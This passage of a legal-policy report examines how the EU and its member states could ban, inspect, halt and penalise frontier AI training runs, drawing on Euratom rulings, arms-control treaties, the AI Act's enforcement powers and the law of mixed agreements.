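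The Commission argued that protecting the public from radiation is a single task, whatever the source. In April 2005 the Court dismissed the case (C-61/03). According to the summary by InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, the judges pointed to the peaceful aims in the Euratom Treaty's preamble. They also noted that the treaty had no exceptions to protect defence interests, unlike the European Community's general treaty, which the same six states signed on the same day. The judges inferred from this that its drafters had never meant the Euratom Treaty to cover military activity and so had seen no need for exceptions.

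That reasoning is open to challenge. Article 84 is a defence exception of a sort, so a lawyer could infer that the other chapters do apply to armed forces. As Nuclear Engineering International noted, the Court left open the possibility that the Commission could seek the information under another treaty power with the Council's support.

The other case had caused far more public alarm. In May 2000 HMS Tireless, a British nuclear-powered submarine, arrived in Gibraltar with a damaged reactor and stayed for about a year for repairs. Verdú Baeza (2006), in *TJCE*, describes a deep social crisis on both sides of the border with Spain. The Commission accused the United Kingdom of breaching a Euratom directive by failing to tell local people what to do in a radiological emergency. Advocate General Leendert Geelhoed recommended dismissing the case, according to Times Higher Education's *Commission's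 case against UK for failing to tell public about radiological emergency* (2005). The Court dismissed it in March 2006 (C-65/04) because the directive could not apply more broadly than the Euratom Treaty.

The Court has rejected a general defence exception in the EU treaties because they contain specific ones, but it excluded military activity altogether from the Euratom Treaty because that treaty contains none. Drafters who want a European AI treaty to bind armies should therefore write that in expressly.

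### Three other ways to divide the work

#### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 requires governments to assess exports of conventional weapons and forbids them to export weapons they know would be used for genocide or certain war crimes. Only states can join, but parts of the treaty concern trade and the movement of weapons within the single market, where the EU already had exclusive powers. The member states therefore could not ratify it on their own authority.

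Council Decision 2014/165, adopted in March 2014 with Parliament's consent under Articles 114 and 207 TFEU, authorised the member states to ratify the Arms Trade Treaty "in the interests of the Union" for matters within the EU's exclusive competence. They used their own powers for everything else. The decision allowed each state to join but did not require it to. Many ratified together a month later, but Greece and Cyprus did so only in 2016. In an AI treaty, a two-year delay in one country would give a developer time to train several generations of models there.

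#### The Chemical Weapons Convention

All 27 member states are parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, but the EU is not. The convention forbids countries, including their armed forces, from developing, making, holding or using chemical weapons under any circumstances. Each country must make violations a crime under its own law and appoint a national authority. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit military sites and private chemical plants.

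The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the member states joined without the EU, shows that such a treaty can ban a whole class of military technology across Europe and open private industry to foreign inspectors without relying on any EU power over defence. However, governments negotiated it before the EU's Court of Justice had developed much of its case law on the EU's exclusive power to make treaties. The convention also restricts the sale of certain chemicals to countries outside it, which is trade policy. Governments joining a similar treaty today would probably need EU authorisation, as they did for the Arms Trade Treaty.

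#### Export controls under the trade power

The EU can also control dangerous technology without a new treaty. The Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) requires a licence to export listed goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its legal basis is the EU's trade power, Article 207 TFEU, although its purpose is largely security. National authorities issue the licences.

In the 1990s, a trade regulation set up the export licensing system, while governments kept the list of controlled goods in a separate foreign-policy decision. In *Werner* and *Leifer* (1995), cases about an industrial oven for Libya and chemical equipment for Iraq, the Court held that an export restriction is still trade policy even if its purpose is security. In 2000 the EU moved the whole system, including the list, under its trade power.

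These cases allow the EU to act for security reasons by qualified majority in a field where it has exclusive competence, which helps supporters of an AI treaty. The EU could use the same power to block exports of AI chips to countries outside the treaty. It could probably also restrict exports of frontier models, since the regulation counts sending software abroad electronically as an export.

But Article 207(6) prevents the EU from using trade policy to enlarge its powers at home. A training run in Germany for German customers involves no export. If a foreign developer rented a cluster in Germany, the regulation might apply when the developer downloaded the finished model, but the training would already be over. The regulation also leaves trade between member states free, except for a short list of very sensitive items. It does not cover weapons as such, because each government licenses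 their export itself.

### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Who is party | Who inspects | Is military activity covered? | European power used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom Treaty | The 27 member states | The Commission | No | Its own treaty |
| Joint safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/193) | 26 member states, Euratom and the IAEA | Euratom and the IAEA | The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans weapons; other military uses can leave safeguards | Euratom's treaty-making power, alongside the states' own |
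| French safeguards agreement | France, Euratom and the IAEA | Euratom, and the IAEA at sites from France's list | No | Euratom's treaty-making power, alongside France's own |
| Nuclear-material protection convention | Member states and Euratom | No international inspectors | Largely not | Euratom's powers, plus national criminal law |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Member states only | Nobody; governments report | Arms transfers, including those by governments | Articles 114 and 207 TFEU, to authorise the members |
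| Chemical Weapons Convention | Member states only | An international organisation | Yes | National powers |
| Dual-Use Regulation | None; it is an EU law | National authorities | Exports of dual-use items, including to foreign armies | Article 207 TFEU |

Only the Chemical Weapons Convention combines a full military ban with inspections of armed forces, and the EU is not a party to it. European bodies inspect only civilian activity. Governments partly made up for this lack of military inspection by individually promising not to build nuclear weapons and letting Euratom help verify the promise. The model treaty's fourth duty, on armed forces, could work the same way.

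### What would carry over to chips and models

Much of Euratom's system for declaring sites would suit large computing clusters because, like nuclear plants, they are expensive, fixed in place and hard to hide. Owners could declare a cluster's design before construction so that inspectors could plan their equipment early. Euratom's 2025 regulation is meant to allow the same early planning for new nuclear installations.

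The nuclear rules are also a good model for setting thresholds. Inspectors count material in "effective kilograms". For enriched uranium, this is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A hundred kilograms of uranium enriched to 5 per cent, typical of power-station fuel, count as a quarter of an effective kilogram, while the same weight enriched to 90 per cent, suitable for a bomb, counts as 81. An AI treaty could similarly weight chips by their speed and the quality of the connections between them. This would be fairer than counting chips alone, because a thousand old chips may be less useful for frontier training than a hundred new ones.

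Nuclear accounting itself transfers less well to AI chips. A plant operator adds arrivals to its opening stock, subtracts departures and compares the result with what is physically there. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for". Inspectors could count chips this way, but they could not tell from the count what the chips had been used for, because a chip looks the same after a banned training run as after weather forecasting. They would also need to monitor the computations or see records of them.

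Material accounting can reveal stolen plutonium because the stock shrinks, but it cannot reveal that someone has copied a finished model, because the original is still there. Euratom's most severe sanction, taking away a company's material, would also achieve little against a developer with a hidden copy. These are strong reasons for an AI treaty to concentrate on chips and on the training run, before a dangerous model exists.

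Common ownership is a less obvious candidate. An EU law transferring every AI chip in Europe to the EU would be very hard to defend, because Article 345 TFEU leaves systems of property ownership to the member states. It would also add little, since Euratom's inspectors get their powers from the safeguards chapter, not the ownership rule. Common ownership makes more sense for the models the joint developer trains. The treaty's parties could own these together and license companies to use them, much as Euratom owns fuel that power companies burn.

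### A Euratom for AI?

The EU's members could remove most of the doubts about legal basis by signing a new treaty that gave a European body express authority over frontier training. The body could forbid a training run whether or not the developer planned to sell the model, which would settle Case B. With clear enough wording, the treaty could also cover the defence ministry in Case D. It could give the body inspectors and the power to join international agreements, and could provide, as Article 106a of the Euratom Treaty does, that the EU treaties do not override the new treaty.

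The main obstacle to a new treaty among all 27 member states is ratification. Under Article 224, the Euratom Treaty could enter into force only after all six signatories had ratified it according to their own constitutions, which took about nine months. A treaty among 27 would have to pass every national parliament, several regional parliaments in Belgium and perhaps a referendum in Ireland. Irish voters rejected the Nice Treaty in 2001 and the Lisbon Treaty in 2008 before approving each in a second vote. The Lisbon Treaty took almost two years from signature to entry into force.

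Adding AI to the existing Euratom Treaty would not be faster, because amendments also need ratification by every member state. Euratom's own flexibility clause, Article 203, lets the Council unanimously create missing powers, but only to serve one of Euratom's objectives, which are all about nuclear energy.

A smaller group of member states could go ahead without the others. In 2012, 25 of the 27 member states signed a separate treaty on budget discipline after the United Kingdom blocked a change to the EU treaties. It took effect once 12 euro countries ratified it. An AI treaty of that kind would have to respect existing EU law, including the AI Act, and developers could still train in the states that stayed out.

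A new treaty would also be hard to correct. The Euratom Treaty has hardly changed since 1957, and even adapting its inspection procedures requires a unanimous Council. But it leaves technical detail to ordinary legislation, so the Commission could replace the reporting rules in 2025 with the Council's approval. An AI treaty would need even more flexibility, especially for its computing threshold, which could be out of date before every parliament had voted on the treaty.

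For commercial training, a new founding treaty is probably not worth the delay. Article 114 would be faster, and if it proved too weak, the EU could turn to Article 352, which requires unanimity but not 27 full ratifications. The case for a new treaty is stronger for armed forces and for the joint developer, where the EU's existing powers are weakest. Even there, the Chemical Weapons Convention is an easier model, because each country can bind its own army by joining the international treaty directly.

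## Who could inspect a data centre, stop a training run and punish a breach?

Whoever had the power to ban frontier training in Europe, someone would have to enforce the ban. Suppose the EU adds a ban to the AI Act and changes nothing else in it. A company rents 10,000 H100 chips in a Portuguese data centre and starts a training run just over the limit of 10²⁵ operations, for a model it plans to sell. The run will take about a month. On the third day, one of the company's engineers writes to the AI Office.

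### Finding out about the run

The AI Office might never have heard of the run without the engineer. Developers must notify it of their largest models, but a developer that is breaking a ban is unlikely to do so. In November 2026, three non-profits told EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Uuk reported that they asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including how much computing a model used.

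The Act's scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, but it has no inspectors of its own. The EU collects figures on data centres' energy use, which might reveal a large cluster but not what its chips are computing.

The model treaty's duty to declare clusters would fill part of this gap. Lawmakers could also impose a reporting duty on companies that rent out chips, which can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, even if they can't see the computation. This duty could work much like the EU rules, based on Article 114, that already require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments.

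### Asking questions and testing the model

Four articles of the AI Act set out the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. The European Commission publishes their current wording as *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*. Only the Commission and its AI Office can use these powers, not national authorities.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and any other information it needs to check whether a developer is complying. If that information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks.

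The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's weights (the internal values that training adjusts) and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission can demand as much access as the developer gives its own employees, and can make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators are doing.

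However, the developer has to provide the access. If it refuses, the Commission can fine it but can't force its way into the network. Article 91 also covers only the model's provider, so the owner of the Portuguese data centre could ignore the Commission's questions. The developer might also deny being a provider because its model is unfinished. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that unreleased models are outside the Act, but arguing the point would take time.

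The European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool of choice. Stanciuc reported that in early December 2026 the Commission was still assessing the replies to questions it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic in October. A month-long training run that began when the questions were sent would already have finished.

### Entering the data centre

The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act appear to solve the problem of access. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), AI Office officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms during the inspection. If anyone obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check whether the planned coercion is arbitrary or excessive,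 but not whether the inspection is necessary. A company that keeps the inspectors out may have to pay up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for every day it does so.

A working paper from the Council of the European Union compared this national assistance to the system in competition law, where Commission officials have searched company offices for decades. In 2008 the Commission fined the energy company E.ON 38 million euros after Commission inspectors found a broken seal on an office door.

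But the new powers of entry apply to certain AI systems, mainly those a developer builds on its own model, and not to models themselves. Inspectors could enter the developer's offices to examine its chatbot, but they would have no clear right to examine a training run for a model that isn't yet part of any product. They also may not be able to enter the data centre, because it belongs to someone else and the powers cover only the premises "of the operator concerned".

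Lawmakers could fix both problems by extending the powers to models and to anyone who hosts a large cluster. There is a practical reason to do this inside the AI Act, since officials may use what they collect in these inspections only for the purposes of that Act. If they found an illegal run while examining a chatbot, they could use the evidence to enforce a ban in the AI Act, but not one in a separate law.

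Euratom inspectors already enter private nuclear plants, so there is a precedent for a European body inspecting private data centres. A government might still invoke Article 346 TFEU to refuse entry if the data centre also handled classified work.

### Why a withdrawal order does not stop the run

Suppose the inspectors get in on the twelfth day and confirm the engineer's account. The company needs another two and a half weeks to finish the training run.

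Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer restrict a model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and can fine a developer that doesn't comply. These measures stop customers from getting or keeping a model. A model in training has no customers, so there is nothing to withdraw. The developer could finish the run and use the model in-house, or sell it outside the EU. The Commission would have to rely on the threat of losing the European market, which might persuade a large developer to stop.

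The AI Office could try to argue that pausing training is a "mitigation measure" under Article 93, since a pause would presumably reduce the risk. But it would first have to complete an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk.

The implementing regulation offers a quicker route in urgent cases. If the evidence suggests an infringement, the Commission may, before opening formal proceedings, order interim measures, "including" keeping a model off the market. The word "including" leaves some room for an order to pause a training run. A developer would object, seemingly with good reason, that the Commission wrote this regulation itself, under articles that let it set procedures for evaluations and fines, and that it can't use procedural rules to give itself a new power.

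A training ban would therefore need an express power to order a halt to a training run. The order should bind the data-centre owner as well as the developer, because the owner can cut off access to the chips in minutes. It should also cover saved copies of the partly trained model, which developers store at intervals in case a run crashes. A developer could otherwise load one onto a cluster in another country and continue training.

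### Could an EU body have the power to halt runs?

Lawmakers could give this power to the Commission without much constitutional difficulty, since the Commission already issues binding orders to companies in competition cases. But some governments might prefer an independent specialist agency, because the Commission also promotes European AI. An agency would have to satisfy the Meroni doctrine, which limits the powers EU institutions can delegate to other bodies.

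The Court of Justice set out the *Meroni* doctrine in 1958. It ruled that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers to an outside body if a court can review their use, but may not delegate discretion so wide that it amounts to making policy. In *Romano* (1981) the Court added that such a body may not adopt acts with the force of law.

#### The short-selling case

The most useful precedent for a power to halt training is a 2012 regulation on short selling, which means selling shares one doesn't own in the hope that their price will fall. The regulation, adopted after the financial crisis and based on Article 114, let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, restrict or ban short selling in an emergency. The United Kingdom asked the Court to annul that power, arguing that ESMA had too much political discretion and that Article 114 was the wrong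 legal basis.

The Court dismissed the case in January 2014, mainly because the regulation set tight limits on what ESMA could do. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), these included the following:

- ESMA may act only against a threat to financial markets or stability that has cross-border implications.
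- National authorities must have done nothing, or not enough.
- ESMA must consult the EU's board for systemic financial risk and notify the national authorities.
- It must review each measure at least every three months.

According to European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU?* (2014), the Court accepted that Article 114 lets lawmakers provide for individual measures on particular products when general rules are not enough to keep a market unified. So a stop order could rest on Article 114 even if it named a single developer. The Court also said that the treaty articles on delegating powers to the Commission do not prevent lawmakers from giving some powers to agencies.

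Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen had advised the Court to annul the power because he considered Article 114 the wrong legal basis. ESMA could overrule a national authority that disagreed with it, which he regarded as "the replacement of national decision-making with EU level decision-making" rather than harmonisation, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Council & Parliament* (2013). He would have used Article 352, which requires unanimity. He did not object to the delegation, because lawmakers had made the basic policy choices.

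The judges did not adopt his argument, but a government that opposed stop orders would surely repeat it. It would be more persuasive in Case B, where the company never sells its model and the link to the market is already weak.

#### A stop order for AI

In one respect, an order to stop a training run would be easier to defend than ESMA's power to restrict short selling. ESMA has to decide when short selling, which is normally legal, has become too dangerous. Under a training ban, lawmakers would already have set the limit, and the agency would only have to establish whether a run exceeded it.

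This favours a limit based on computing power. Counting operations is technical work, and a court can check the result. If the law banned models above a certain level of capability, the agency would have to judge which abilities counted and how to test for them, which comes closer to making policy. The agency probably couldn't change the limit by itself, because lawmakers must settle the essential elements of a law.

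ESMA has used its own power cautiously. When markets crashed in March 2020, it lowered the threshold at which investors had to report short positions, but it left bans on short selling to national authorities. An AI agency might be just as hesitant to shut down a project worth billions.

Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk by copying the rules for failing banks. The Single Resolution Board, another EU agency, draws up a rescue plan, and the Commission can endorse it within 24 hours. The Court has held that the plan has no binding effect without this endorsement, as Chambers' *No standing without direct legal effect* explains. However, the board says it may decide by itself not to rescue a bank. An AI agency could similarly clear a suspicious run by itself but need the Commission's endorsement to halt one.

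### Fining the company

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently broke the rules. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It generally has five years from the end of the breach to impose the fine. Each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

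For a large developer, 3 per cent of turnover could be hundreds of millions of euros. A young company with almost no sales would face at most 15 million. At two euros per chip per hour, the Portuguese run would cost about 14.4 million euros, so the maximum fine would roughly double its cost. Investors who hoped for a model worth billions might well take that risk. A training ban would need a higher maximum fine (competition law allows up to 10 per cent of turnover) and probably a power to make the company delete the model.

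### Sending people to prison

The model treaty's third duty requires each party to make breaches punishable under its own law. The EU has no prisons or criminal courts of its own, so police, prosecutors and judges in the member states would have to enforce those laws. Europol, the EU's police agency, can help analyse evidence, but the EU treaties reserve coercive measures for national authorities. The European Public Prosecutor's Office deals with crimes against the EU's budget.

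The EU can, however, tell member states what to criminalise. Article 83(2) TFEU lets it set minimum rules on offences and penalties by directive, if this is essential for enforcing a policy in a field it has already harmonised. The EU would therefore have to adopt the training ban before or alongside the criminal directive. If the ban rested on Article 114, the directive would, like the ban, need a qualified majority in the Council and Parliament's approval. The EU first used this power in 2014, when it required member states to set a maximum sentence of at least four years for serious insider dealing.

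A government can suspend the procedure if it thinks a draft would affect fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system. National leaders then have four months to look for a compromise. If they fail, nine or more countries can go ahead by themselves.

Denmark does not take part in these criminal-law directives and can't opt in to individual ones. Danish voters rejected a more flexible arrangement in a 2015 referendum. Ireland can choose case by case whether to take part, normally within three months of a proposal, and can also join later. It joined the 2014 directive on market abuse, but Denmark did not.

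The training ban itself would bind both countries if it rested on Article 114. Both would also have to punish breaches with effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties, a standard the Court set for breaches of EU law in a 1989 case about fraudulent Greek maize exports. Denmark could choose to copy the directive's offences into its own law, but the Commission could not sue it merely for setting sentences below the directive's minimum.

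A company might face both a Commission fine and a national prosecution. The EU's Charter forbids trying or punishing anyone twice for the same offence in criminal proceedings, and large administrative fines can count as criminal for this purpose. The European Parliament and Council reminded member states of this rule in the 2026 amendments, since national penalties under the AI Act may be criminal. The simplest solution would be for the Commission to fine the company and Portugal to prosecute the directors who ordered the run.

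### If the member state does nothing

If Portugal's police and prosecutors do not act because its government wants the investment, the Commission can bring infringement proceedings against Portugal. Another member state can also do so, after giving the Commission three months to state its view.

| Step | What happens | Realistic time |
|---|---|---|
| Warning letters (Article 258 TFEU) | The Commission writes twice and normally allows two months for each reply | A few months if urgent; often one to three years |
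| First judgment (Article 258 or 259) | The Court rules on whether the state broke EU law, normally without a fine | About two years |
| Second judgment (Article 260) | The Court imposes a lump sum, a daily penalty or both on a state that still has not complied | Another two to four years |
| Interim order (Article 279) | The Court tells the state what to do while a case is pending | From a week to a few months after the request |

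The Court can impose financial penalties on a state in its first judgment if the state has failed to report the national laws that carry out a directive. That would help with a directive on criminal penalties. Otherwise, financial penalties can take years. The Commission opened a case about Hungary's asylum rules in December 2015 and won the first judgment in December 2020. In June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay 200 million euros, plus a million for each further day of delay.

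Interim orders are much faster. On 20 July 2017 the Commission asked the Court to stop Poland from logging in the ancient Białowieża forest, and a week later the Court's vice-president provisionally ordered Poland to stop most of it. But the Commission had sent its first warning letter 13 months earlier.

In another Polish case, the Czech Republic complained that the Turów coal mine was draining its groundwater. In May 2021 the Court's vice-president ordered Poland to stop mining at once. Poland refused and never closed the mine. From September it owed 500,000 euros a day. The two governments settled in February 2022, and the Commission deducted about 68 million euros from Poland's EU funds.

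The Turów order is probably the closest precedent for a court order against a training run, because it told a government to shut down an industrial site. The Commission could make a strong case for urgency, since nobody can reliably retrieve a finished model once people have copied it. But the order would bind only the government, which would still have to act against the company. That extra step and the warning letters make infringement proceedings too slow to stop a single month-long run. They are better suited to dealing with a government that has never appointed inspectors or passed the necessary criminal law.

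A national civil court might act sooner. In *Muñoz* (2002), a case about the labelling of grapes, the Court of Justice held that traders must be able to sue a competitor for breaking quality rules in an EU regulation. By the same reasoning, a developer that had obeyed the training ban could ask a Portuguese judge for an injunction against a competitor that broke it, perhaps within days. This would work best if the ban were in a regulation, because private parties generally can't enforce a directive against each other.

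### Where the Court's power stops

Most of these routes depend on the Court of Justice, so they would be of little use if EU governments limited military training runs through the common foreign and security policy.

In September 2024, the Court clarified the limits of its authority over that policy. The applicants, KS and KD, were close relatives of people who had disappeared or died in Kosovo in 1999. They sought damages because they believed that an EU mission set up in 2008 had failed in its duty to investigate such crimes properly. The judges held that they could examine acts and omissions "not directly linked to political or strategic choices", according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Common foreign and security policy (CFSP)* (2024). They could therefore consider how the mission chose its staff, but not the Council's decision to remove the mission's executive powers.

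Genini, in *The Role of the Political Question Doctrine in the EU’s CFSP Integration Process*, compares this to the doctrine under which courts leave political questions to politicians, and sees the ruling as a significant step towards deeper integration. CEJE (2024), a centre for European law in Geneva, is more reserved, noting that the limits of the Court's jurisdiction are still undefined, particularly in defence.

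Companies may have somewhat better access to the Court than this suggests. In *Neves 77 Solutions*, decided on the same day, Romania had fined a broker and confiscated its payment for breaking a foreign-policy ban on certain arms deals. The Court agreed to interpret the ban because the Council should have put it into an EU regulation, which the Court could have interpreted. But that reasoning depended on the special rules for sanctions, so it might not help a developer accused of illegal training.

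Suppose the 27 governments agreed, as a matter of foreign policy, to keep their armed forces below the treaty's limit, and sent EU inspectors to check. If an inspector leaked a defence contractor's secrets, the contractor could probably sue for damages, because handling documents is not a strategic choice. The Court would probably have no jurisdiction if a defence minister ordered a training run above the limit, because choosing a country's weapons is highly strategic. The Commission could not bring infringement proceedings over the minister's decision, and the Court could not order the ministry to switch off its cluster.

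## What gaps could open if the EU and its members both join?

The EU can probably bind the companies that train frontier models, but only the member states can reliably bind their own armies. A treaty with all four of the model treaty's duties would therefore almost certainly be a mixed agreement. The EU and up to 27 member states would then each have to ratify it, vote in its meetings and answer for breaches. Each of those steps has caused trouble in earlier treaties.

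### Why treaties become mixed

Some treaties have to be mixed and others are mixed by political choice, but it isn't always clear at the time which kind a treaty is.

In 2016 the Commission believed that the EU could conclude its trade agreement with Canada (CETA) without the member states, but it proposed a mixed agreement because their governments insisted. A year later, in its opinion on a similar agreement with Singapore, the Court of Justice held that some of the investment rules required the member states' participation. Hurrelmann (2023) likewise gives investment as the main reason CETA goes beyond the EU's trade power.

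Member-state governments would probably want to join the model treaty themselves even if it placed no duty on armed forces, judging by France's insistence on votes under the Council of Europe's AI convention.

### One parliament can hold up the rest

A mixed agreement between the EU and one other country normally needs approval from every member state. On 6 April 2016 the Netherlands held a referendum on one such agreement, an association agreement with Ukraine covering trade and political cooperation. According to the Electoral Council's *Results of the referendum on the Association Agreement with the Ukraine* (2016), 61 per cent voted against it. Turnout was 32.38 per cent, just above the 30 per cent needed for a valid result. The vote was advisory, but the Dutch government did not want to ignore it, so about 2.5 million people, a fifth of the electorate, held up an agreement that all the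 other member states had ratified.

EU leaders adopted a decision that December to restart ratification, as Verfassungsblog's *Towards a Solution for the Ratification Conundrum of the EU-Ukraine Association Agreement?* (2016) describes. They stated, among other things, that the agreement did not promise Ukraine EU membership or military protection. The Dutch parliament then approved it, and it took full effect in September 2017, 17 months after the referendum.

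CETA has taken much longer. Wallonia, a Belgian region of 3.6 million people, delayed its signature in October 2016. Ten years later, nine member states still had not fully ratified it, according to The Canadian Press' *Hungary's new government tables legislation to ratify EU trade deal with Canada* (2026): Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, France, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy and Poland. Hungary's government had just sent a ratification bill to parliament, and Ireland was expected to finish soon. Canada's ambassador to the EU, Jonathan Wilkinson, predicted that several countries would move towards ratification within 12 to 18 months.

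Governments signed CETA before researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's frontier models. An AI development treaty that took as long to ratify could easily be obsolete by the time it entered into force.

#### Provisional application

The usual remedy for delay is provisional application. Under Article 218(5) TFEU, the Council can let a treaty take effect early for matters within the EU's powers. Most of CETA, including its tariff cuts, has applied this way since 21 September 2017, but the member states' part has to wait. According to HillNotes (2025), from Canada's Library of Parliament, the parts not yet in use include the protections for investors and a new court for their disputes with governments.

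The EU could likewise apply an AI treaty's training ban to companies early, if it had already passed a regulation to enforce the ban. The duty on armed forces would have to wait until the member states ratified the treaty, unless they agreed to apply it provisionally and their constitutions allowed this. The ban might therefore cover companies for years without covering armies.

Provisional application also reduces the pressure to ratify. The Canadian Press' *Brussels removed talk of ratifying Canada trade deal in EU summit text* (2026) reported that, according to Wilkinson, Brussels had removed a passage about ratification from the joint statement of an EU-Canada summit in Montreal.

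One country might still be able to end provisional application for everyone. In 2016 the Council promised to end it for CETA if a member state's ratification failed permanently and its government formally notified the EU. The Cypriot parliament voted against CETA in 2020 and the French Senate did so in 2024, but neither government has given that notice. The Council would be wise not to make the same promise for an AI treaty, because one parliament could then lift the ban on companies across Europe.

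Negotiators can also split a treaty in two. After the Court's opinion on the Singapore agreement, the EU moved investment protection into a separate agreement, and the trade agreement took effect in 2019 without ratification by the member states. An AI treaty could similarly put its military duties in a separate protocol.

### When some member states stay out

A treaty among many countries can take effect after a fixed number of ratifications, even if some countries haven't ratified it. It may then bind the EU but only some of its members.

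This happened with the Istanbul Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on violence against women. The EU signed it in June 2017, but some governments strongly opposed it, and six member states had not ratified it by November 2020, according to Agence Europe's *EU can conclude Istanbul Convention without common agreement of all Member States*. The Council was waiting for a "common accord", in which every government agrees to be bound by the national part before the Council votes on the EU's part. The Commission complained that this practice blocked treaties that a qualified majority already supported.

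The European Parliament asked the CJEU whether the Council had to wait for a common accord among the member states. In Opinion 1/19 (October 2021), the Court held that the Council may wait for one but may not require it. The Council may prolong its discussions to win over more governments, but a qualified majority can end them and call the vote at any time. The EU joined in 2023, although several member states still had not.

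Several governments had warned the Court that the EU might become liable for obligations that only the states that had not joined could fulfil. The judges answered that each party to a mixed agreement acts within its own powers, and that any liability under international law would not invalidate the EU's decision to join. Castillo de la Torre (2022) notes the Court's reluctance to discuss how international law can accommodate mixed agreements. The drafters of an AI treaty would have to deal with that problem themselves.

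If the EU joined the AI treaty, Article 216(2) TFEU would bind even a member state that had not ratified it to the EU's part of the treaty. That state could not lawfully let its companies ignore the ban, but its army would remain free to train frontier AI.

### Who answers for a breach?

If Japan joined the treaty and learned of a banned training run in Europe, it would need to know whether to complain to the EU or to a national government. Many treaties therefore require the EU to make a declaration of competence, which sets out the matters on which its members have given it powers.

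The EU made a declaration of competence in 1998, when it joined the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. It claimed exclusive competence over the conservation of fish stocks. For pollution from ships, it claimed exclusive competence only where the convention affected existing EU rules. An appendix listed the relevant EU laws.

Ireland and the Commission later disagreed about what this meant. Ireland argued that, in shared fields, the EU had taken on only those matters that had become exclusive. The Commission argued that it had taken on shared matters even where it had no rules at all. In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (2006), the CJEU held that the EU had taken on shared matters wherever it had some rules of its own. Other parties to the treaty, such as Japan, could hardly have worked that out from the declaration.

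Declarations also go out of date. The EU has since replaced two directives from the 1998 list that the judges relied on heavily, one on environmental assessments and the other on ships carrying dangerous goods. When it joined the Stockholm Convention on long-lasting chemical pollutants in 2004, the EU avoided this problem by using vague wording that gives other countries very little information. The EU accepted responsibility for obligations "covered by Community law in force" and added that its competence was "subject to continuous development".

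A declaration for an AI treaty would soon be out of date. If the EU joined and then amended the AI Act a year later to ban training, much of the responsibility for Case A, where a company trains a model in order to sell it, would move from the member states to the EU. A court ruling on the Act's development exclusion could move it again.

If a treaty doesn't divide liability between the EU and its members, they may be liable together. The Court of Justice took that view in 1994 about an aid agreement with African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. The position is different when the EU concludes an agreement alone. In 2015 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that only the EU would be liable for breaches of its fishing agreements with other countries.

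The law-of-the-sea convention contains a better remedy than the declaration. Any party may ask the EU and its members which of them is responsible for a specific matter. If they do not answer within a reasonable time, or give contradictory answers, they become jointly and severally liable, so the other party can claim the whole amount from any of them. An AI treaty would need to set a deadline of days, since a frontier training run may last only a month.

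#### The EU's interest in its members' compliance

The EU has good reason to make its members keep their treaty promises, because it may be held responsible if they break them. The Court gave it a legal means of doing so in a case about the Étang de Berre, a saltwater lagoon near Marseille, where a hydroelectric plant was releasing large amounts of fresh water and silt. The Commission sued France under a mixed agreement on pollution in the Mediterranean, although the EU had no specific law on such discharges.

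In *Commission of the European Communities v French Republic* (2004), the CJEU ruled against France. It held that it could hear the case because EU law already covered much of the field. It reasoned that France owed compliance to the Community as well as to the other countries, since the Community had "assumed responsibility for the due performance of the agreement".

Under the ruling, the Commission could argue that a member state that ignored an AI treaty's duty to declare computing clusters was breaking EU law, even if the EU had not yet passed a law on declaring them. The argument would work only if EU law already covered much of the field, which is debatable for computing clusters. The argument would fail for a ministry's own training run in Case D if, as seems likely, that run lies outside the EU's powers.

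### Two voices in one meeting

Treaties on fast-moving technology need regular amendment, and the EU's members may disagree about what to propose. In July 2005 Sweden proposed adding PFOS, a chemical used in firefighting foam and stain repellents, to the Stockholm Convention's list of banned substances. The EU and its members had discussed which substances to propose but had not agreed on PFOS, and the Commission sued Sweden for acting alone.

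Sweden replied that the EU had made no decision, and that a member state may act in a shared field when the EU does not. The Court of Justice disagreed in *Commission v Sweden* (2010). It inferred from the Council's earlier conclusions and a working group's minutes that there was a common strategy of not proposing PFOS yet, partly because of the cost of helping poorer countries comply. It held that Sweden had breached its duty of sincere cooperation by departing from that strategy.

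The convention's voting rules made matters worse, because the EU casts as many votes as it has members in the convention but may not vote if any of them votes separately. If Sweden had voted for its own proposal, the EU could not have used its block of votes, and if the EU had voted against the proposal, Sweden could not have voted to defend it. The convention's parties restricted PFOS in 2009, a year before Sweden lost the case.

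The United Kingdom had objected that such a strict duty would give the EU an exclusive power in practice that it did not have in law. Delgado Casteleiro and Larik make a similar criticism in *The Duty to Remain Silent*, arguing that the Court has turned a duty of best efforts into a duty on member states not to act.

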